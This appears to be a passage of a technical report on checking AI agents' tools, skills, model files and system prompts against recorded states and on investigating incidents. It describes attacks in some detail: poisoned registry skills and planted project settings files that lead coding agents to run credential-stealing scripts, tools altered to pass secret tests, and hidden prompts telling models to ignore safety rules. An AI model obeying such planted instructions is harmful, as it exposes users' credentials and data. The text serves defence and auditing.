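In the example, 2/γ² is 2/0.25 = 8, and 2(n + k)/δ is 20/0.05 = 400. The natural logarithm of 400 is about 5.99, and 8 × 5.99 is about 47.9, so 48 test inputs are enough.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which states that the average of m independent scores between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by at least γ/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mγ²/2). If no candidate's average is off by that much, the genuine tool has the lowest average. With ten candidates and 48 inputs, the probability that at least one average is off by that much is at most 20e^(−6), or just under 5%.

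Extra impostors add little work per tool, since 100 candidates would need only 67 inputs each. Small differences take many more inputs to detect, and with ten candidates and γ = 0.1 the number rises to 1,199. ProbeID normally selects no tool when two candidates have similar scores. To guarantee that it selects the genuine tool in the example rather than none, it would need 192 inputs.

The shop's situation is simpler because only one mail server answers at the address it uses. That server may not be the genuine one, so ProbeID decides whether to accept the tool by comparing its average score with a fixed limit. With n + k = 1, the formula shows that 30 inputs would be enough to refuse, with 95% probability, a replacement whose expected score is more than 0.5 above the genuine tool's.

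These guarantees assume that the test inputs are a random sample and that one call does not affect the next. γ is also measured on the test inputs, which may not resemble the agent's actual calls. An attacker who altered only the handling of orders above 500 dollars would escape detection if no test order was that large. The inputs must also stay secret, because an altered tool that recognized them could answer them correctly and misbehave on other calls.

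### What ProbeID found

Chen and colleagues repeated their recorded tests on 59 real tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the researchers had fixed the version of every server. Three were weather tools whose content had been legitimately updated. A fourth recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and its results gradually changed completely, probably because an online service behind it had changed.

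The other three changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions. All three allowed either of two major versions of a library that checks inputs, so the new installation used a different one and the error messages changed. A lockfile would have prevented this. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of the seven cases.

They also tested whether ProbeID could protect an agent. In 16 tasks, they replaced some tools with altered copies that gave wrong answers. They called a task tainted if at least one wrong answer reached the agent.

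| Result | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Tainted tasks | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Tool calls with wrong answers | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tool calls refused | None | 102 |

In a separate run, ProbeID did not refuse any unaltered tool. All the remaining wrong answers came from two altered tools, whose changes did not show up on any of the test inputs. One of these tools worked on data that earlier calls had to create, and the tests never created any. The benchmark counted every task as successful with and without ProbeID, so an agent completing its task does not show that a tool was sound.

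The test of ProbeID was small, and the researchers wrote the altered tools themselves. A full check can take minutes on a slow remote tool, and every legitimate update that changes the tool's responses requires a new recording. Because each check actually runs the tool, the shop could use ProbeID on order lookups but would need a test account for refunds and e-mails.

ProbeID cannot detect theft that leaves the responses unchanged. If the e-mail company's server sent each message and returned its usual confirmation, but also forwarded a copy to someone else, every test would match. This could explain the order details that turned up at an unknown address in September. The shop would need other evidence to find out, such as the e-mail company's sending logs.

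### Skills altered after they became popular

In July 2026, an attacker built up an audience with harmless skills and then altered the skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the attacker copied the code and skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a nearly identical name. The copied skills appeared on the skills.sh registry on 5 July, when their files were still identical to the originals.

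On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide in seven places. Agents that followed it would download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. The program collected passwords and access keys. The skills' main files still described ordinary tasks, but they referred agents to the setup guide if Paperclip needed installing. Someone who read only the main file would not have seen the malicious command.

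The skills ranked eighth on the registry's trending list that day and stayed available until 2 August, by which time the registry had counted more than 1.7 million installations. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* stresses that this is the number of downloads, not victims. Many of the skills referred to one another, so one user could account for several installations. The same attacker published two packages on PyPI in July, and other researchers identified one within two hours and the other within an hour. The skills lasted about three weeks, which suggests that defenders were watching skill registries much less closely than PyPI.

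If an operator had installed one of these skills on 8 July and recorded a digest for every file, a comparison after an update on 12 July would have shown the malicious setup guide. A digest of the main file alone would not have covered the guide.

The digests would not have shown what the downloaded program did, because the attacker could replace it on the server at any time. A skill can become dangerous in this way even if its own files never change. The security firm AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a harmless test skill, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. The skill linked to a web page that AIR could rewrite after scanners had approved the skill. The shop's manifest should therefore list every outside address that a skill mentions, and the scaffold should save a copy of whatever the agent downloads from those addresses.

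Zenity Labs has published the digests and server addresses from the Paperclip campaign, so investigators can search stored files and network logs for them. GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. However, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still have to delete the copies on their own machines.

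### Files that run when a project opens

Coding agents can pick up malicious instructions without anyone installing a skill. Many of them read settings from the project folder they are working in, so an attacker who can add files to a shared project can change what the agent does. The attack of 5 June 2026 on Microsoft's Azure/durabletask repository, mentioned earlier, worked this way. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, lists the five files that the attacker added:

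| File | Effect |
|---|---|
| .claude/settings.json | Made Claude Code run the malicious script at the start of each session |
| .gemini/settings.json | Did the same in Gemini CLI |
| .cursor/rules/setup.mdc | Told the agent in the Cursor editor that it had to run the script to set up the project |
| .vscode/tasks.json | Made the VS Code editor run the script when someone opened the folder |
| .github/setup.js | Contained the script, 4.6 megabytes of disguised code that stole credentials |

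The project was safe to download but not to open in these programs. Three of the settings files ran the script automatically. The fourth, for Cursor, contained only a written request, so its effect depended on whether the agent followed it.

The change had several suspicious features. The attacker's note described a code change, but the attacker had not modified any source file. The note also contained a marker that stops automated tests from running. The recorded date was 9 March 2020, six years too early. Whoever makes a change can set this date, so investigators should rely on the hosting service's record of when the change arrived. The name on the change is not conclusive either. Kurmi thinks someone may have used another contributor's access and falsified the name.

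A list of installed packages would not include any of these files. The shop's developers can search each outside project for such settings before opening it, and record digests of the settings they have approved. They should run this check in a program that does not act on the files, because asking a coding agent to inspect the project could start the script when the agent opens it.

### Why most alarms are harmless

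Tool definitions often change for ordinary reasons, so most alarms will not come from attacks, even if the check never makes a mistake. For example, a hypothetical company uses 10,000 tools. In one month, suppliers edit 330 definitions for ordinary reasons and an attacker alters one. Pinning detects all 331 changes, but only one of the 331 alarms, or about 0.3%, comes from an attack.

The figure of 330 assumes that tool definitions change at Bharti's monthly rate for registry descriptions, but they may change more or less often. The single attack is invented, though such attacks do seem to be rare. Kraishan's scanner examined the code of 14,353 servers and found no obvious malicious instructions in the tool definitions it extracted. However, it extracted definitions from only 4,238 code repositories and would have missed well-disguised instructions.

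The company can look first at the changes that are most likely to matter. The numbers below are also hypothetical:

| Alarms | Harmless | Malicious | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changed definitions | 330 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Changes that add an instruction for the model, a new input or a new destination | 33 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Changes from this smaller group that the supplier does not recognise when asked | 3 | 1 | 25% |

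The company should use this sorting to decide what to examine first, but should not dismiss the rest, because a malicious change may look trivial. An attacker who controls a supplier's account can publish a convincing release note, so staff should ask the supplier about a change through a contact they already know, not through an address given in the new definition.

Small operators can review changes more easily. If an operator's agent uses five tools and their definitions change at the same rate, the operator will get about two alarms a year and can read every change in full.

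## Checking the model and its system prompt

Reviewers can't compare two versions of a language model by reading them, as they can with a tool definition, because a model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. An operator that holds the model's files can at least compute their digests. The shop uses a hosted model, so it has only the model's name, its replies and whatever the provider chooses to report.

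### Hashing a downloaded model

Suppose the shop switches to a downloaded model, such as Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. It would receive a folder of files and would also need an inference engine, the program that loads the weights and computes replies. The weights take up nearly all the space, but an attacker could change the model's behaviour without touching them:

| Part | What it does | What an attacker could do with it |
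|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens, the word fragments the model works with, and numbers them | Swap the numbers for "approve" and "decline", so that a refusal reaches the customer as an approval |
| Chat template | Arranges the system prompt, tool definitions and messages into the text the model receives | Insert an extra instruction whenever a message mentions a refund |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights to the model's own | Train the model to behave differently |
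| Loading code | Builds the model in memory, if the publisher supplies its own code for this | Run any program on the shop's machine |
| Inference engine | Computes the replies | Alter them on the way out |

In LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, the engine replaces a table of weights W with W + BA (leaving out a scaling factor). The adapter can be small because B and A are much thinner tables than W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 64 columns wide and A is 64 rows deep, the adapter for that table needs only 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained adapters of this width on 500 harmful questions and answers, and could measure a change in the models' replies after a single pass through the examples.

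The shop should therefore record a digest for every file in the folder and for every adapter, along with the exact version of the inference engine and the options it starts with. The options matter because many engines can quantise a model while loading it, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. The files on disk would still match the manifest, but the model in memory would give slightly different replies. The shop should also load the model from a read-only copy, so that nobody can swap a file after the digest check.

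The digests can differ even when the weights are the same, because publishers sometimes split the weights into a different number of files or save them in another format. An investigator can check whether the weights themselves changed by loading both copies and comparing the numbers table by table. A backdoor that was already in the weights when the shop recorded them will not cause a mismatch.

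### Signing model files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a format for signing models in 2025. The publisher's signing tool computes a digest of each file and lists the digests in an in-toto statement, a format also used to record the provenance of software packages. The publisher signs the list, either through Sigstore or with its own key or certificate, and places the signature in a separate file beside the model. One signature covers the whole model folder, including the tokenizer and chat template.

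To check the signature, a user recomputes the digests and compares them with the list. By default, the check fails if a file is altered, missing or extra. It covers only the signed folder, so the inference engine and any adapter from elsewhere need their own checks. Volunteers often publish quantised copies of popular models. The original developer's signature cannot match these copies, so a user who downloads one has to trust the volunteer.

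NVIDIA began signing the models in its NGC catalogue in this format in March 2025. Adoption elsewhere seems patchy, and Hugging Face, the largest site for downloadable models, does not require signatures. An operator therefore can't treat a missing signature as suspicious, whereas it could treat missing provenance as suspicious in a package whose earlier releases all had it. The shop could still use the format to sign the model folder it has approved, and have each machine check that signature before loading the model.

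### What a hosted model's name promises

For a hosted model, the shop's manifest has to rely on identifiers that the provider supplies. OpenAI has used all three of the common kinds:

| Identifier | Example | What the provider promises | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | gpt-4o | A current version of the model | The weights and everything else |
| Dated version name | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | The same trained model until the provider retires it | The hardware, the inference engine, and filters on inputs and outputs |
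| Configuration identifier | The system_fingerprint field in a reply | A new value when the provider changes its serving setup in a way that may affect replies | Anything the provider leaves out of the identifier |

The shop's manifest names the alias support-model-latest. The shop should request a dated version instead, and log the model name and any configuration identifier returned with each reply. If the identifier changed the day before customers' order details began to leak, an investigator would have a reason to question the provider. An unchanged identifier would be weak evidence that nothing had happened, because the shop cannot check how the provider computes it. Some interfaces return no configuration identifier.

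### Faults behind an unchanged name

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some Claude models give worse replies, though the models' names did not change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problems entirely to infrastructure. The weights presumably stayed the same, so their hash would still have matched even if a customer had been able to check it.

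From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change made this worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests. A customer who reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again with the next message. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

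On 25 August, a configuration mistake on some servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. At about the same time, Anthropic rewrote the code that picks the next token and removed an older workaround. This exposed a flaw in a compiler, software that translates programs for the chip, that sometimes excluded the most likely token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's account dates the rewrite to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another, so an investigator matching it against logs would have to allow for both.

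Anthropic's usual tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy protections also limited its engineers' access to users' conversations, which made the complaints harder to investigate. The company opened an investigation in late August and fixed the faults on its own service between 2 and 16 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of dated status notices, reported on 12 September that one fault had also affected Claude Opus 3. Operators should keep copies of such notices, which may be the only outside record of when a hosted model malfunctioned.

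How much the faults affected customers also depended on the service they used to reach the model. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude too, and the routing error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon, or 0.0004% through Google. The other two faults did not affect their customers. The shop's manifest should therefore name both the model and the service used to reach it.

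### System prompts as public references

The shop can check whether its own system prompt exactly matches the manifest. But a provider may add instructions that the shop never sees, and someone at the provider can change them.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of xAI's Grok without authorisation, which caused the replies about South Africa mentioned earlier. According to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review and to publish its prompts on GitHub, where anyone could see each change.

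Outsiders could then use the published prompt as a reference state. In July 2025, for example, the software developer Simon Willison used the public history to find a new line telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. He could quote the exact wording, which would have been impossible two months earlier.

But a published prompt may differ from the one in use. That same month, xAI blamed antisemitic posts by Grok partly on a sentence in its system prompt, but that sentence appears nowhere in the published history. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison attributed the gap to xAI updating the collection by hand and suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use. Until a company does that, an investigator who finds no change in the public history can't conclude that the prompt stayed the same.

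Most providers do not publish their system prompts. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their main models. In April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major laboratory to do so for its chat products, although xAI's GitHub page still listed its prompt collection in August. Willison also turned Anthropic's archive into dated versions so that readers can see what changed between two models.

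These archives are of limited use to the shop, which uses its model through an API. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its website and mobile apps, and omit some tool descriptions. xAI's collection also included text that the company places before API customers' own prompts, according to the Future of Life Institute, which is the part a business customer would want to save. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in their reports on each model, so regulators may hold a copy that customers don't have.

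### Testing a model by its replies

An outsider can also test a hosted model by sending it prompts and comparing its replies with those of a trusted copy. A model's output is partly random, so even identical models can give different replies to the same prompt. The tester therefore needs many replies from each model to judge whether both sets could have come from the same one, which statisticians call a two-sample problem.

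Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write the null hypothesis, the assumption that the provider is honest, as

P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x

where the left side is the probability that the provider's service gives reply y to prompt x, and the right side is the probability that the promised model would. The test looks for evidence against this assumption.

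The tester first chooses prompts, which should resemble ordinary traffic because, as with tests of tools, the provider must not recognise them. The tester then picks a statistic, a number that grows as the two sets of replies become less alike, and a limit above which the test raises an alarm. The limit determines the false-alarm rate, the share of honest providers for which the test would raise an alarm. At the usual rate of 5%, a shop that tested an honest provider every week would get two or three false alarms a year. A test's power is the probability that it raises an alarm when the provider has substituted another model.

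Researchers developed most of these tests to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model. The shop is more concerned about attackers, but detecting an attacker's replacement model is the same statistical problem.

### Early tests and quantised models

Cai and colleagues tried several ways to check which model was responding and found most of them weak. They trained classifiers to distinguish the replies of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself sometimes revealed its family but almost never its size or precision, and a system prompt instructing it to claim to be Llama defeated this test in many cases. Scores on standard exams barely differed between a model and its 8-bit version. On one general-knowledge exam, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit version 77.84%.

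They also tested a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It measures how similar two replies are by counting the positions where their tokens match, then compares the average similarity within each set of replies with the average similarity between the sets. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the tester shuffles all the replies, splits them into two new sets, and repeats this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the original, the test flags the difference.

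With smaller models, this test usually missed even a complete switch to an 8-bit version. It did better with larger models, but when the 8-bit version gave only 20% of the replies, the test detected the switch about 5% of the time, which is about as often as it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

Zhu and colleagues designed the rank-based uniformity test to need fewer requests. For each of 100 prompts, the tester gets one reply from the provider and 100 from a local copy of the model, then ranks the provider's reply among the local ones by how unlikely its words are for the local copy. A reply that is more unlikely than 73 of the 100 local ones has a rank of 0.73. If the provider runs the same model, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

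The test measures departures from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ )²

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. With only four prompts, evenly spread ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the actual ranks are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, then ω² is about 0.02. If they are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, it is about 0.61, well above the limit of a little over 0.4 that gives a false-alarm rate of 5% for four prompts.

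Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted replies from none to all and averaged the test's power over that range. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64, higher than MMD's in each case. For 8-bit versions it was between 0.05 and 0.13, so the test missed most of these substitutions. The test was much better at detecting hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with averages between 0.86 and 0.90. This may be the more useful result for the shop, since someone who tampered with a provider's prompt would probably change the replies far more than quantisation does.

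### Why honest providers look different

Two honest providers can run the same model and give measurably different replies. They may use different temperatures, limit the choice of tokens in different ways, discourage repetition, or add a short system prompt, and many do not document these settings. A test that treats one local setup as the only honest one may wrongly flag all of these providers.

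Small technical differences can also cause false alarms. Zhu and colleagues found that MMD flagged one provider's copy of the Mistral model in every trial. The provider's replies lacked the leading space that the local copy produced, which shifted every character by one place. After they restored the space, the test flagged the copy in only 21% of trials.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, broaden the null hypothesis to deal with this. Their test counts a provider as honest if any of a whole set of reasonable setups could explain its replies. It relies on the idea that a different setting shifts all the replies slightly, whereas a substitute model that answers some of the requests produces a few replies that stand out from the rest. API-TAIL works as follows:

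1. The tester collects one reply to each of 200 prompts and has a local copy of the model score how surprising each reply is. The score is z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation, where "expected" means what the local copy's own replies would average.
2. The test finds the temperature at which the scores of all 200 replies add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the shift that an honest provider's settings cause.
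3. It counts the replies whose score is still above 3.
4. It raises an alarm if the count exceeds a limit. The tester sets the limit beforehand by running the local model under 16 to 19 honest setups and finding, for each one, the count that 95% of honest tests stay at or below. The highest of these counts becomes the limit.

For example, if a reply's total surprise is 125, the expected total is 80 and the standard deviation is 12, its score is (125 − 80)/12 = 3.75 and the reply counts as unusual. The limits were between 5 and 8 unusual replies out of 200 in the four combinations of model and reply length that Mei and colleagues tested.

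They tried the test on 26 services run by independent providers, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Gemma-4-31B-it. No service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They then simulated dishonest providers by replacing some replies with real replies from other models. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution with a probability of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. One test cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

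The remaining settings all involved the previous release of the same Qwen model. With short replies, API-TAIL detected the old release 33% or 42% of the time, depending on which company served it. With long replies from the developer's own platform, API-TAIL never detected the old release when it answered 10% of the requests, and detected it 7% of the time when it answered 25%. This is a serious gap, because an old release under a new name is a plausible substitution.

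| | MMD test (Cai and colleagues) | Rank-based test | API-TAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 25 passages from Wikipedia | 100 real user messages | 200 user messages, programming tasks and mathematics problems |
| Local replies | A comparison sample | 100 for each prompt | None for these prompts, but many beforehand to set the limit |
| What counts as honest | One setup | One setup | Any of 16 to 19 setups |
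| Substitutes | 8-bit versions | 4-bit and 8-bit versions, retrained models, hidden prompts, other models | Other models, including close relatives |
| Result | About 5% power at 20% substitution | Average power of 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit versions | At least 69% power at 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings |

The results are not directly comparable because the researchers disagree about what a provider may do. Cai and colleagues treat an undisclosed 8-bit version as a substitution. Mei and colleagues count reduced-precision versions as honest setups, so API-TAIL will tend to accept them. An operator who paid for full precision might prefer the stricter definition, even though attempts to detect 8-bit versions from text alone have mostly failed so far.

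Mei and colleagues also ran adapted versions of MMD and the rank-based test against their wider range of honest setups. Neither detected any of the 10% substitutions in the main comparisons, possibly in part because these tests were not designed for such a range. But the range matters, because when Mei and colleagues left out the setups that discourage repetition, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service rose to 26.9% on short replies.

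They also set aside ten services that used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompts or ignored the requested temperature. API-TAIL flagged one of these, which openly added a system prompt, in 79% of tests with short replies and 99% with long ones. The shop would want to know about such a prompt, but it could not tell from the alarm alone whether the service had added a prompt or was running a different model.

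### Seeing a substituted reply

If a substitute answers one request in ten at random, the probability that a tester who sends n requests receives none of its replies is 0.9ⁿ:

| Requests | Probability of receiving no substituted reply |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35% |
| 22 | 10% |
| 44 | 1% |

Forty-four requests are therefore enough to be 99% sure of receiving at least one. At the 0.8% rate of Anthropic's routing error in early August, it would take 574.

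API-TAIL needs several hundred requests to detect 10% substitution because a tester usually can't recognise a substituted reply. If a customer asks where order 1001 is, both the genuine model and the substitute may answer "It shipped on Tuesday." Even an odd reply could be one of the genuine model's rare ones, so the tester has to collect enough odd replies to rule out chance.

The calculation also assumes that each request has an independent one-in-ten chance of reaching the substitute. Anthropic's faulty routing tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. If a provider's system works that way, 44 messages in one conversation may provide little more evidence than one. The shop should spread its test requests over separate sessions and different times of day, and send them through the account its agent uses.

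### Checking replies against known weights

Comparing a provider's reply with a local one word for word is not a reliable check, even with the temperature set to zero so that the model always picks the most likely token. Cai and colleagues tried this with two models and 100 prompts, and the providers' replies never matched their local ones exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips and engines add in different orders. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may then differ too.

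Some providers also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues call these the strongest evidence available from software, but the values vary somewhat between machines. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, and Anthropic did not return them.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes Token-DiFR, a method that allows for this noise by measuring how far a reply departs from what the known weights would have produced. The provider and the checker agree on a seed, which determines a random amount to add to each candidate token's score at each position. The provider selects the token with the highest total. The checker then runs the finished reply through its own copy of the model, adds the same random amounts, and measures how far each returned token's total falls below the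 highest. Because the checker calculates the scores at each position from the text the provider returned, an early difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison.

Suppose the provider returned "sent", but the checker's copy gives "shipped" a total of 7.412 and "sent" 7.409. The gap of 0.003 is probably rounding. If the total for "sent" were only 5.6, the gap of about 1.8 would suggest a different model or different settings. In the researchers' experiments, 300 tokens of output were enough to distinguish a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly. Tests that use text alone often need hundreds of replies.

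The method needs the weights, the seed and the provider's way of choosing tokens, so the shop could not use it on a hosted model whose weights are secret. The provider could let an independent auditor with access to the weights do the checking. It could also run the model in a trusted execution environment and attest to the weights it had loaded. Cai and colleagues tested this on one NVIDIA H100 and found that throughput fell by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. They consider this the most robust solution, but customers cannot adopt it without the provider's cooperation.

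### Testing a model from the past

If the shop discovers in October that its agent behaved strangely in September, it needs replies that somebody saved in September to check how the model behaved then. A new test would show only how the model behaves now, and the provider may since have retired the model, moved the alias to a new version or quietly fixed a fault. For example, someone who began testing Claude on 20 September 2025 would probably have found nothing wrong, because Anthropic had finished its repairs two days earlier.

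If the model's weights are public, the shop's ordinary logs may be enough to check the model. API-TAIL and the rank-based test both need only one reply from the provider for each prompt, so an investigator can download the weights and run the local part of either test later. The logs must contain the complete inputs, outputs and settings, which the shop should already be keeping. The investigator would also have to set the limit using prompts like the shop's own, because Mei and colleagues set theirs using general conversations, programming tasks and mathematics problems.

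If the weights are secret, the investigator can only compare the model's replies with its earlier ones. When the shop approves the model, it should save many replies to each of a fixed set of prompts, then resend some of those prompts every day. If order details began to leak on 22 September, the investigator could compare replies from before and after that date with a test such as MMD, which doesn't need a local copy of the model. A difference would show that something in the service had changed, though the change could be a harmless update.

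Such a comparison can miss a substitution if too few replies are saved. In Mei and colleagues' tests on long replies from an outside provider, the previous Qwen release secretly answered 10% of requests. API-TAIL detected this 41% of the time with 100 requests, 69% with 200 and 93% with 400. An operator that saved 20 test replies a day would need 20 days to collect 400, and a substitution that lasted a weekend would leave only 40.

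## Comparing the agent with its record after an incident

After an incident, an investigator seldom knows whether to suspect the model, a tool or a package, so has to check all of them without destroying evidence. The investigation has seven steps: preserve the evidence, set the time interval, find which versions ran during it, make the three comparisons, look for an authorised cause for each difference, test whether an altered part could have caused the harm, and state how certain the result is. The November 2026 attack on the package behind the shop's scaffold is a realistic example.

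### The attack on agent-framework

On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, on PyPI. In *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) confirms for Microsoft that both releases were unauthorised and contained code that steals credentials. The attacker did not alter version 1.26.0 or the framework's other Python packages.

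Agent-framework is a metapackage, a package that contains hardly any code and mainly installs other packages. The framework's own code is in agent-framework-core. Both malicious versions installed the genuine core, version 1.26.0, so agents kept working normally.

The theft relied on a little-known feature of Python. Whenever Python starts, it looks for files ending in .pth in the folder of installed packages and runs any line in them that begins with "import". Version 1.26.1 added a .pth file whose single line started the malware in the background every time Python started in that environment, even if nobody used the framework. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that the malware collected variables with words such as TOKEN, KEY or AZURE in their names, common credential files, and secrets from up to 300 other running processes. It also requested new access tokens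 from Azure. It sent the results to an address at webhook.site, a public service for inspecting web requests.

Microsoft's statement gives the date but not the times, which have to come from other sources. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) agrees with Read on when the two versions appeared, and TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports how long PyPI took to withdraw each one.

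| Time on 17 November (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:35 | Version 1.26.1 appears |
| 20:57 | SafeDep flags it as malicious |
| About 21:06 | PyPI withdraws it |
| 21:08 | Version 1.26.2 appears |
| 21:12 | SafeDep flags it as malicious |
| About 21:16 | PyPI withdraws it |

The exposure windows were therefore about 31 and 8 minutes. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* cites the security firm Aikido for a slightly later end time, about 21:20, and Read reports that both versions were gone by 21:30. An investigator should use 21:30, because a window that is too long only adds some checking. That limit applies only to downloads from PyPI itself, because a company's internal mirror could have kept serving a saved copy for days.

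Nobody has publicly explained how the attacker gained access. SafeDep found that a PyPI account created that day had permission to publish agent-framework and five related packages. The account may have uploaded both versions, but neither PyPI nor Microsoft has confirmed this.

Suppose that at 20:52 UTC that evening the shop rebuilt its container image to include an update to the base image. The build job ignored the lockfile, resolved the permitted range `==1.26.*` afresh, and installed 1.26.1. The next morning the shop fixed a typo in the system prompt and rebuilt the image from scratch. That build installed 1.26.0, because PyPI had withdrawn the other two versions. On 1 December, the shop's cloud provider reports that someone at an unfamiliar address is copying customers' orders with the key orders-read-07.

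An enforced lockfile would have kept the shop on 1.26.0. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* claims that lockfiles would not have protected anyone, because the releases came from the genuine publisher. Users could not recognise the releases by their source for that reason, but a lockfile made on 16 November would still have excluded 1.26.1. Taylor lists builds without a fixed version or lockfile among the ways users received the malicious code.

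### Preserving the evidence

The shop can disable the stolen key at once, because it does this at the cloud company and leaves the agent's machine as it was. It should not restart or update the agent yet. The investigator starts with whatever would disappear soonest:

1. Switch off any software that automatically replaces failed containers, then cut the agent off from the network.
2. Pause the container and save the machine's memory, which may hold code that never reached the disk.
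3. Copy the disk, including the files that the container wrote after it started. Replacing a container usually deletes these.
4. Copy the stored images, the package caches and any internal mirror that could have supplied packages.
5. Export the logs of the build server, the network, the cloud services and the agent, and suspend their scheduled deletion.
6. Compute a digest of each copy, so that anyone can later confirm that it has not changed.

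On a machine infected in this attack, using pip to check the installed version of agent-framework would probably start the credential theft again, because pip is itself a Python program. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* nonetheless suggests running `pip show agent-framework` for this check. According to KBY Technologies, the security firm JFrog warns that `pip uninstall` carries the same risk. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* reports that StepSecurity advises isolating a machine before anyone runs Python or pip on it again.

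The investigator can instead attach a copy of the disk to another machine and read the version from a folder name, agent_framework-1.26.1.dist-info. If a colleague has already run pip, the network log may contain a request to webhook.site made after the investigation began. If someone hastily restarted the container, its start time will be later than the first report of the incident.

The EU AI Act makes part of this step a legal duty for some operators. Article 73(6) requires a provider that has reported a serious incident to investigate it. The provider must inform the authorities, but does not need their permission, before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes.

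The rule covers providers of high-risk systems and would not normally bind the shop. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, so the duty should take practical effect only on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

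### Fixing the interval and the versions

The interval should begin at the last moment when the stolen key was certainly safe. The shop issued orders-read-07 on the morning of 16 November, so a thief must have obtained it between then and 1 December. Investigators who count back from the date of the harm tend to choose an interval in which nothing changed. The shop ran the same image from 18 November onwards, so an investigator who looked back only a week would find that every component matched.

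Clocks can cause the same kind of error. The shop's build server keeps its log in New York time, so 20:52 UTC appears as 15:52. Someone who compared this with the UTC times in a security advisory would conclude that the build ran almost five hours before the attack. The investigator should convert every log to UTC and check each clock against an event that two systems recorded, such as a download that appears in both the build log and the network log.

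The next task is to list the resolved versions that ran in the interval. Each session in the agent's activity log carries the number of the manifest record that applied to it, and the stored records supply the versions:

| Record | agent-framework | agent-framework-core | In use (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.26.0 | 1.26.0 | Until 17 November, 21:04 |
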